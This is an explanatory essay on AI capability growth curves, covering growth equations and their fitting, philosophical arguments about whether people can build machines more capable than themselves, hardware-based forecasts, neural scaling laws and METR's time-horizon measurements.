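# Intelligence growth curves and the building of machines more capable than people

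## The claims at issue and the shapes a growth curve can take

An intelligence growth curve is a graph or equation that shows how the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems changes over time. Capability means how well a system performs intellectual tasks, and plotting it requires choosing a measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes two common measures, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The testing organisation METR defines the time horizon by the length of task a model can complete. The research group Epoch AI produces the index by combining many benchmarks into a single score.

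Interest in such curves predates the measurements. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that outdid every person at intellectual work "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers used the word "singularity" for this idea and several others. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of the term, from steadily accelerating technology to literally infinite progress, and complained that authors conflate them.

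### Three claims that people run together

Much of the current debate mixes three claims. The predictability claim is that capability follows a curve regular enough to forecast. The surpassing claim is that people will build machines more capable than themselves. The feedback claim is that those machines will build better machines and so change the shape of the curve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the claims in a similar way on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that the mild forms of the claims support one another, since advances in technology lead to further advances, and minds produce technology, so better minds should produce more of it. The strong forms, however, contradict one another. His example was Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Anyone who extends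 it smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that those machines will not change the pace of chip design.

The surpassing claim does not require acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear" takeover in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If people stay at 100 points and machines start at 20 and gain 10 a year, the machines draw level after eight years and lead by 10 points after nine. Progress need not be predictable either, since a field that advances by rare, irregular breakthroughs could produce a machine more capable than people in a year nobody had forecast.

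Growth can also be predictable even if the other claims are false. Capability might follow its equation closely and then level off below the human level, exactly when forecasters predicted.

The feedback claim looks more dependent on the others, since in Good's version a machine must first outdo people at everything, but a weaker version drops that condition. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for any case of AI helping to make better AI, even when people still do almost all the work. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which are useful for improving AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. In their model, only the narrow ones determine whether algorithmic progress speeds itself up. A system that was superb at tuning training software and mediocre at most other work could therefore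 make algorithmic progress speed itself up. People might also build a machine better than themselves and see no explosion, because new ideas had become harder to find or some other input had run short.

So evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for another. A straight line through a decade of test scores supports the predictability claim. A sharp upward break that nobody expected might support the feedback claim, but it would count against the predictability claim.

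### What goes into AI progress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by independent experts, attributes progress at the frontier to three technical inputs: computing power (usually called "compute"), algorithms and data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the same three and adds human capital, because skilled people produce the others. The inputs have grown at different speeds. For the most compute-intensive models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts annual growth at about fivefold in training compute and 2.5-fold in the size of training datasets. It puts the gain from better algorithms at two to six times a year.

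That last figure measures algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new training method gets the same result from half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Other estimates they collect, which cover different parts of the training process, range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, a spread wide enough to affect any forecast that depends on the number.

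Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses it as its core input because it combines hardware and software progress in one figure. At the growth rates above, effective compute rises between 10-fold (5 × 2) and 30-fold (5 × 6) a year. An earlier paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain by a 300,000-fold rise in the compute used for the largest training runs to get 7.5 million. The paper cautioned that the 25-fold figure might not represent AI as a whole and was probably conservative, since a method that makes something possible for the first time is hard to express as an efficiency gain on an existing task. Effective compute still has this problem, because it treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more chips, which describes some advances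 poorly.

In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency together produce a capable system. Gains in efficiency come from research labour and the compute that researchers use for experiments. Feedback begins when AI systems supply some of the research labour. It can also come through sales, when revenue from better systems pays for more chips.

### One equation, several shapes

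Many models of this feedback start from one line:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is the level of capability (or of efficiency, in some models), t is time, k is a positive constant, and p is the growth exponent. The left side is the speed of improvement. The exponent sets how strongly that speed depends on A. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p, which leaves it unchanged if p = 0, doubles it if p = 1 and quadruples it if p = 2. Sandberg writes the exponent as φ and Ord writes it as r, which other authors use for a different quantity, the return to research.

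For any p other than 1, starting from a level A₀, the solution is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

and for p = 1 it is A₀ × e^(kt). With A₀ = 1 and k = 1 the main cases are these:

| p | Solution | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | Straight line |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | Faster than a line, slower than an exponential |
| 1 | e^t | Exponential, doubling every 0.69 units of time |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | Hyperbola, infinite at t = 1 |

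The differences come from the percentage growth rate, which is k × A^(p−1), found by dividing both sides of the equation by A. When p is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, though A never stops rising. When p is exactly 1, the rate is constant, and when p is above 1, it keeps increasing. In that last case, economists would say that the elasticity of improvement with respect to A is greater than one, meaning that a 1% higher A brings more than 1% faster improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining acceleration when the growth rate keeps increasing while staff, chips and every other outside input are held fixed. They also let the elasticity change during the process, so growth can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

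None of these curves has a ceiling. The standard way to add one is the logistic equation,

dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/L)

where L is the ceiling. While A is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A nears L the bracket shrinks towards zero. The result is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which is steepest at its inflection point, halfway up.

Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate keeps rising, and singular when the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. In the basic equation, any p above 1 produces both, but Ord shows that growth can be superexponential without being singular. If dA/dt equals A × log A instead of a power of A, the growth rate rises without limit, yet A is finite at every date. In his simpler example, a measure grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. This growth is superexponential, but it follows roughly e^(0.05t²),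 which has no singularity.

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Ord doubts that any researcher in the field expects it, and Sandberg compares it to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying. A model with p = 2 might accurately describe several years of progress, until a limit it leaves out begins to matter. That is a reason to keep such models, but it also means that the date of the singularity is not a forecast of any particular event.

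### How alike the curves look at the start

Every curve starts at a level of 1 with k = 1, and the logistic has a ceiling of 10. The doubly exponential row comes from one of Sandberg's examples, dA/dt = A × (1 + log A), which grows faster than an exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time.

| Curve | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 0) | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 4.0 |
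| Logistic, ceiling 10 | 1.09 | 1.55 | 2.15 | 6.9 |
| p = 1/2 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 6.3 |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 20 |
| Doubly exponential | 1.11 | 1.91 | 4.30 | about 190 million |
| p = 2 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.0 | infinite since t = 1 |

At t = 0.1 all the curves are within 2% of one another. At t = 0.5 the linear, logistic and exponential curves run from 1.5 to 1.65, so a test with a 10% error could hardly separate them, although the logistic will level off at 10 and the exponential will pass 20 at t = 3. Even at t = 0.9 the p = 1/2 curve, which grows without limit, is only about 2% away from the logistic. A mildly singular curve is just as hard to spot. With p = 1.1 the values are 1.67 at t = 0.5 and 2.57 at t = 0.9, close to the exponential, but the curve becomes infinite at t = 10.

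Real forecasters are worse off than the table suggests, because they do not know k and have to estimate it from the same data. Suppose the true curve is the one with p = 2, and someone fits an exponential to it up to t = 0.5. With k = 1.39, the two curves agree at t = 0 and t = 0.5 and differ by at most about 6% in between. At t = 0.9, the fitted exponential gives 3.5, but the true value is 10.

The ceiling of an S-curve is especially hard to estimate from early data. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but almost none about the force that will eventually slow growth. They construct a family of curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from the exponential stretch of such a curve would not reveal its ceiling.

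They also ran 500 simulated trials, each using five noisy points from the lower part of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages may be close to 1 partly because the researchers allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centered on 1. They also caution that any single trial is far less certain than the average.

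The errors are also biased in one direction. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) reports that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure permits, and that noisier data make the bias worse. Sandberg and colleagues find the same tendency to place the inflection point close to the present. Their best-known example is oil. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising while later forecasters continued to announce an imminent peak. Because oil is finite, the forecasters had good reason to expect a ceiling, but they had no comparably sound way of knowing when production would reach it.

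None of this favours exponential growth. The data show no ceiling, but they don't rule one out, and they don't indicate whether growth will accelerate.

### Reasons for a trend to continue

A good fit alone is therefore weak support for an extrapolation. We also need to know something about the process that produces the trend. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes an argument of this kind. It claims that growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past progress, that these inputs can plausibly keep growing at near their historical rates for another five years, and that this growth will continue to improve capability. Each step can be checked separately. Whether chips and power stations can keep pace is partly an engineering question. It is harder to establish that capability will keep improving. Researchers have measured how performance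 improves with compute and data on a few metrics (the "scaling laws"), but applying those relationships to larger systems is also an extrapolation, though a better informed one.

For those who distrust all such modelling, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, proposes Lindy's law: with no other knowledge, one should expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend of age a has a chance of a/(a + x) of surviving another x years. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 makes it seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The rule is a useful check on anyone sure that the curve is about to bend, and Alexander lists several forecasters who predicted a bend too early. But the result depends heavily on the start date, and he admits he doesn't know what the assumed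 probability distribution means for AI.

Arguments from inputs have a different weakness. People did the research behind past growth in algorithmic efficiency, so hiring and human working speed helped set its pace. If AI systems take over a large share of that research, the past growth rate will no longer be a guide to the future one, and forecasters will need a new reason to expect any particular curve.

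## Whether people can build machines more capable than themselves

The claim that people can build machines more capable than themselves could be false in principle. Some philosophers and mathematicians believe they have found something that a mind can do and no machine ever could. If they are right, no amount of computing power will enable a machine to do it.

### Turing's case

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Typing keeps voice and appearance out of the game, and the interrogator can ask about anything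 from poetry to chess.

Turing's case that a machine could do well at the imitation game starts from what he called the universality of digital computers. With enough storage and the right program, one digital computer can imitate any machine that moves in steps between definite states, so engineers don't need new hardware for each new ability. The question is then whether any program could play the game well on an ordinary computer with enough memory and speed. Turing guessed that about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would be enough, compared with about 165,000 in the machine then running at Manchester.

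Writing the program looked harder. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need fifty years to write 10⁹ digits, even if they threw nothing away. As a shortcut, he suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. An experimenter would teach one "child machine", see how well it learned, alter it and try again. This is a kind of evolution, but Turing expected it to be faster than natural evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness doesn't have to wait for a random mutation to fix it.

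Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and he spent much of his paper answering objections. One of them bears directly on whether machines can outdo their makers. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of all machines, a machine might work faster than its designers but would never produce an idea they had not put there.

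Turing replied that Lovelace's lack of evidence for originality in machines was not evidence against it. The Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any later digital machine that did originate things. Another version of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked how people could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed planted by a teacher. He also rejected the claim that machines never surprise us, saying that they often surprised him because he had not worked out all the consequences of his instructions.

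Turing had a better answer to the idea that programmers must foresee everything their machines do: machines can learn. The programmer specifies how the machine learns, but what it ends up doing also depends on what it is taught. A teacher may therefore know every rule in the child machine's original program and still have little idea what is going on inside it after its education. This refutes that idea, but it doesn't show that the machines will have good ideas. On that point Turing offered only a comparison with a pile of nuclear fuel. In most minds, an idea sets off less than one further idea on average and the activity dies away, but in a few "supercritical" minds it sets off a whole theory. He left open whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

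### Thinking and performing

Turing's game tests only what a machine does. Professor Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by the strictest version of this standard, a person could know that a machine thinks only by being that machine, and could know that someone else thinks only by being that other person.

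In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. To people outside, his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2010) that this argument applies even to an emulation of a whole human brain, which might behave like a person and still have no mind.

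Even if Searle is right, the answers that come out of the Chinese room are still correct. Chalmers therefore sets the objection aside and measures intelligence by behaviour alone, since machines that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. A growth curve also needs a behavioural measure, because it plots performance. Searle's argument matters a great deal for whether machines have minds, but it gives no reason to expect a limit on what they can do.

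### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, but his argument does not depend on these dates. He also adds "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as war, an energy shortage, a law against the research, or a lack of interest in it. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of will or a decision to prevent the research. Lacking the capacity itself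 does not count as a defeater, so if people were not clever enough to build AI, the first premise would be false.

He supports the first premise with two arguments. The emulation argument starts from the claim that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts behave and interact according to laws. People will become able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves, and a system that behaves like a person counts as AI. The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too.

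Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolves on very few planets, everyone who wonders about it will find that it evolved on theirs, so our own existence is weak evidence of how hard the process is. Intelligence that evolved separately on Earth, perhaps in octopuses, is better evidence. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers accepted that such doubts leave the evolutionary argument in a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

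For the second premise, he argues that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Machine learning seems to qualify, since engineers can usually improve a working learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

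Emulation does not look extendible, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more capable than the original. This is a problem for Chalmers, because his best argument for the first premise relies on a method that doesn't support the second. He answers that emulated brains could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, and that researchers could experiment on them to find an extendible method. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about future research and less certain than the claim that the brain obeys physical laws.

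Someone could still reject the second premise by arguing that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the limit, and he adds that speed and numbers would matter even if it had. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being would outperform any person or institution that has ever existed, even though its methods might be no better than the scientists' own.

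The third premise depends on Good's argument that better designers will design still better designers. Chalmers identifies its crucial assumption as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is δ times as intelligent as its human makers, and every machine can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself. Then the nth machine is at least δⁿ times as intelligent as people. With δ = 1.1, the 49th machine passes 100 times the human level. If the gains instead halve with each machine, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine ever exceeds about 1.21 times the human level.

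The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains would approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had assumed a minimum gain at every step. This answers the formal objection but doesn't show that real gains have a minimum. A teacher in one of his audiences parodied the argument by predicting a "teaching explosion", in which a "superteacher", better than anyone at teaching teachers, would train still better teachers, and so on. Hardly anyone expects this to happen, partly because a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better. Showing that AI design is different would require evidence about AI design itself.

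Even in the halving case, the machines finish 21% above their makers. The claim that machines can surpass people therefore needs only the first two premises. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is about a stronger claim, that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate and cause a discontinuity in human history.

### Gödel's theorem

The emulation argument assumes that the brain is a machine and that people can build another machine to match it. The best-known attempt to refute this uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system strong enough for simple arithmetic, a formula that in effect reads "This formula is unprovable in the system." If the system could prove the formula, the formula would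 be false. So a consistent system cannot prove it, and the formula is therefore true.

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that any machine that produces truths of arithmetic by definite rules corresponds to a formal system. The machine therefore cannot produce a certain formula as true, although a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. Adding that formula to the machine's axioms creates a different machine with a different unprovable formula. Even a machine with a built-in procedure for adding such formulas endlessly has a formula it cannot prove. Lucas concluded that no machine can do everything a mind can do.

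Turing had already considered an argument of this kind. He wrote that people give wrong answers too, and that someone who shows one machine failing in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas answered that he wanted to show that minds and machines differ, not that minds are superior, and for that he needed only one thing that a mind can do and a given machine cannot.

But in giving that answer, Lucas concedes the point that matters for whether machines can surpass people. He granted that a machine might outdo the human mind in nearly all respects, and that the question it cannot answer is a niggling one. He also allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction might begin to have a mind of its own, but he would then not call it a machine. Even if Lucas is right about all of this, people could still build something more capable than themselves.

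Many philosophers think Lucas was wrong. Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies only to consistent systems, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Hilary Putnam suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people treat their contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas in an inconsistent formal system every statement is provable.

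*The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes other replies. Paul Benacerraf observed that nobody can write down the Gödel formula for a system without understanding the system in detail, and a system that matched a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. C. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that does not show that they have powers beyond those of a machine.

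The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. In the 1994 version, which he regarded as central, he supposes that a formal system F captures all his mathematical reasoning. He knows that his reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that he is F. He can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, which contradicts the assumption that his reasoning is the reasoning of F′. He concludes that no such F exists.

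Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found this argument much more interesting than the other Gödelian argument in the same book. According to the encyclopedia, he thought its weakest step was the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound, and he tried to show that this claim alone leads to a contradiction. McDermott pointed out that mathematicians accepted a faulty proof of the four-colour theorem from 1879 until 1890. Penrose answered that correctable slips don't matter and that only what mathematicians find "unassailable" has to be sound. McDermott thought that word was too vague to support the argument.

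Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. His theorem doesn't establish which is true.

Penrose's account of the mind also leaves open the possibility of building one. He attributes the mind's non-computable element to quantum processes in the brain. Chalmers points out that if physical processes in a brain can produce this element, engineers might be able to use the same processes in an artificial system. If Penrose is right, an ordinary computer could not match a person, but another kind of machine might.

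### Skill, bodies and complexity

Hubert Dreyfus argued that skilled people do not rely on explicit rules, so a machine that works by following rules will never match them. Turing had discussed a simpler version of this argument. No rule book tells a driver what to do when the red and green lights come on together, and no set of rules could cover every such case. Turing agreed with that but denied that it shows people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from the laws of nature that govern a person's body. People may lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey the laws of nature.

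Chalmers's reply to Dreyfus is similar. Dreyfus denied that the brain manipulates symbols according to rules, but he allowed that it might be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units. People can build such networks too. Dreyfus had a good objection to programming intelligence by hand, which Chalmers also doubted would succeed, but the objection is much weaker against a machine that learns.

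Other critics have argued that intelligence needs a body or a culture. Chalmers answers that builders could supply both, by putting AI in robots that live among other intelligent systems or by simulating an environment along with the brain. Turing thought a machine would need less than this. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. If the critics are right, machines will cost more to build and may have uneven abilities, doing badly at tasks that depend on physical experience. But this doesn't show that people can't build machines more capable than themselves.

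Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith use the mathematics of complex systems to make a stronger claim, that no computer will match human intelligence. They argue that human intelligence comes from a system too complex for any mathematical model to capture adequately, and that computers can only run mathematical models. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky raised a related worry about Chalmers's argument, suggesting that the brain might be too complex to emulate and evolution too complex to repeat.

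Chalmers answered Plotnitsky mainly by allowing more time. He guessed that people could simulate individual brain cells and their connections by the end of this century, and he allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure and a century after that for bodies and environments. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". They are a fair response to the claim that emulation is difficult, but they don't answer Landgrebe and Smith, who say that it is impossible.

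Turing's discussion of the nervous system offers a better reply. He accepted that a small error about the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what follows, so a digital computer could not predict exactly what a given brain will do, but it doesn't need to. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine that gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer asked for the value of π could imitate the analyser by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities. It would not match each of the analyser's answers, but an interrogator would find the two machines very hard to tell apart.

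In the same way, a machine can answer a question as well as a person without giving the answer any particular person would have given. Complexity is therefore a serious problem for copying an individual brain, but a smaller one for training a machine to do intellectual work. A defender of the objection could reply that some human activities, such as open-ended conversation, are too irregular for a machine to learn from examples. That may be true, but it is a claim about particular tasks, and people can test it.

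### What success or failure at a task shows

Many of the objections Turing collected have the form "no machine will ever do X", where X might be learning from experience or having a sense of humour. He thought people arrived at them by generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which had one narrow purpose. A single machine that does X refutes such an objection, while a machine's failure at X is much weaker evidence for it. When the engineer Igor Aleksander argued from existing AI that human-level AI was far off, Chalmers replied that the distance might count against forecasts of years, or perhaps decades, but was little evidence against a claim about centuries.

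A machine's success at a task is also limited evidence that it is more capable than people. Lucas noted in 1961 that machines could in many respects produce truths of arithmetic far better than people, but this did not make them more capable in general. Calling a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human requires a common scale for the two, and whether one exists is disputed.

Chalmers gives a version of his argument that doesn't need the scale. It compares one ability at a time, starting with one that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, and each better programmer can build a still better one, programming ability will rise. Other abilities will rise with it only to the extent that they are correlated with it, and correlations found in people may not hold in machines. A person who can prove difficult theorems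 can almost always plan a train journey, but a machine that can prove the same theorems might not be able to.

When a machine beats the best people at a task, it shows that people can build a machine more capable than themselves at that task, but any other task needs separate evidence. As machines surpass people at more tasks, those who think machines could never do so in general have to say which of the remaining tasks no machine could do, and why. Lucas is unusual in having named one, recognizing the machine's own Gödel formula as true, but very little other intellectual work depends on it.

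## The case that capability grows along a steady, predictable curve

For most of computing's history, machines did too little intellectual work for anyone to plot their progress against people's abilities. Forecasters who wanted to predict when human-level AI would arrive plotted the speed and price of hardware instead, because those records went back decades.

### Forecasts from hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain by starting with the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), each of the million fibres in the optic nerve signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten such images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000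 × 10, or a billion instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec extended the trend in computing power per dollar until a cheap machine reached his estimate of the brain's computing power. He put the date in the 2020s.

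The weakest step is multiplying by size, which assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Even a large error here moves the date less than one might expect. Katja Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, cites Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that simulating the brain's spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is about 10,000 times Moravec's figure if one operation counts as one instruction. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, so if computing power doubles every 18 months, the higher estimate delays the date by about 20 years.

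The date also depends on the growth rate. In 2009 Moravec noted that price reductions had slowed since 1990 and that a home computer now managed about 10,000 MIPS. He expected the remaining gap, again a factor of 10,000, to take another 20 or 30 years. Those figures imply a doubling every 18 to 27 months. (How his dates and Kurzweil's turned out is a matter for the later section on past forecasts.)

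The inventor Ray Kurzweil generalised the method from computers to technology as a whole. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that people expect the future to resemble the past because an exponential trend looks flat in its early stages. In an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he started with two equations. The speed of computation V is proportional to the world's knowledge W, and knowledge grows at a speed proportional to V:

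V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. But Kurzweil thought his data showed the growth rate itself rising exponentially, partly because society also devotes more and more resources to computing. The simplest equation with that behaviour is Ord's example of growth that is superexponential but not singular:

dA/dt = k × A log A

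If y stands for log A, this becomes dy/dt = ky, so the logarithm of A grows exponentially. The solution is A(t) = A₀ raised to the power e^(kt). Suppose A starts at 2 and e^(kt) reaches 2 after ten years. Then A is squared every decade, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and its percentage growth rate doubles each time. This growth isn't steady, but anyone who knew the constants could predict it as well as steady growth.

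### From computing power to intelligence

Both men were extrapolating trends in computer hardware. To forecast machine intelligence from those trends, they had to assume that enough computing power leads to intelligence. Moravec wrote that the growth of computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive. His evidence was that AI programs had improved about as fast as researchers got faster computers.

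In an exchange on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether the pace of research depends on the median researcher's computer or on the most powerful one available to any researcher. If it depends on the median, Hanson argued, a field could speed up greatly by firing most of its researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest, and he asked whether Moravec would endorse that. Moravec wrote in the same exchange that full intelligence would need terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as fast computers.

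Neural scaling laws later gave the premise some support. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the losses of many models with a formula that researchers now call the Chinchilla law:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large both became. The fitted exponents were near 0.3. If both were exactly 0.3, using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text would halve the part of the loss above E. Each halving would take about a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

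More computing improves models at a rate that engineers can estimate before they train a larger one. But the formula depends on data as well as compute, and it describes a type of network that somebody first had to invent. It also predicts loss, and people can't tell from a given fall in loss which new tasks a model will be able to do, so forecasters of capability needed a measure closer to the work people do.

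### How METR builds a time horizon

METR measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run much faster.

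The researchers then timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, collecting more than 800 attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where the researchers had no usable human times, they relied on estimates. This is still a weakness. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's later, larger set have lengths estimated by an expert instead of measured.

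Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits these results with a logistic curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The length of the task is t, and β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds β and h for each system. When t equals h, the input to σ is zero and the probability is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

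Suppose a system has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.86 (with natural logarithms). The curve then gives it an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task, 50% for a one-hour task, 20% for a five-hour task and 6% for a 25-hour task. The fivefold gap between the 80% and 50% horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the system works alone. The system usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. In METR's running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

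Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line by least squares. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes, a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For the 80% horizon, the doubling time is 204 days.

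Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not force the points onto a line. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves for the horizon's growth, and both fitted the models released up to March 2025 much worse than an exponential. It rejected the S-shaped logistic curve because it saw no sign of slowing, though other analysts have since fitted S-curves to the data.

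The slope of the trend is more reliable than any single point on it. If the tasks are unusually easy for machines, every model's horizon is too long, and the line shifts upwards without getting steeper. Kwa and colleagues found, for example, that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. A horizon measured against maintainers would be much shorter. But even if every horizon were ten times too long, each milestone would arrive only 3.3 doublings later, a little under two years at the original rate.

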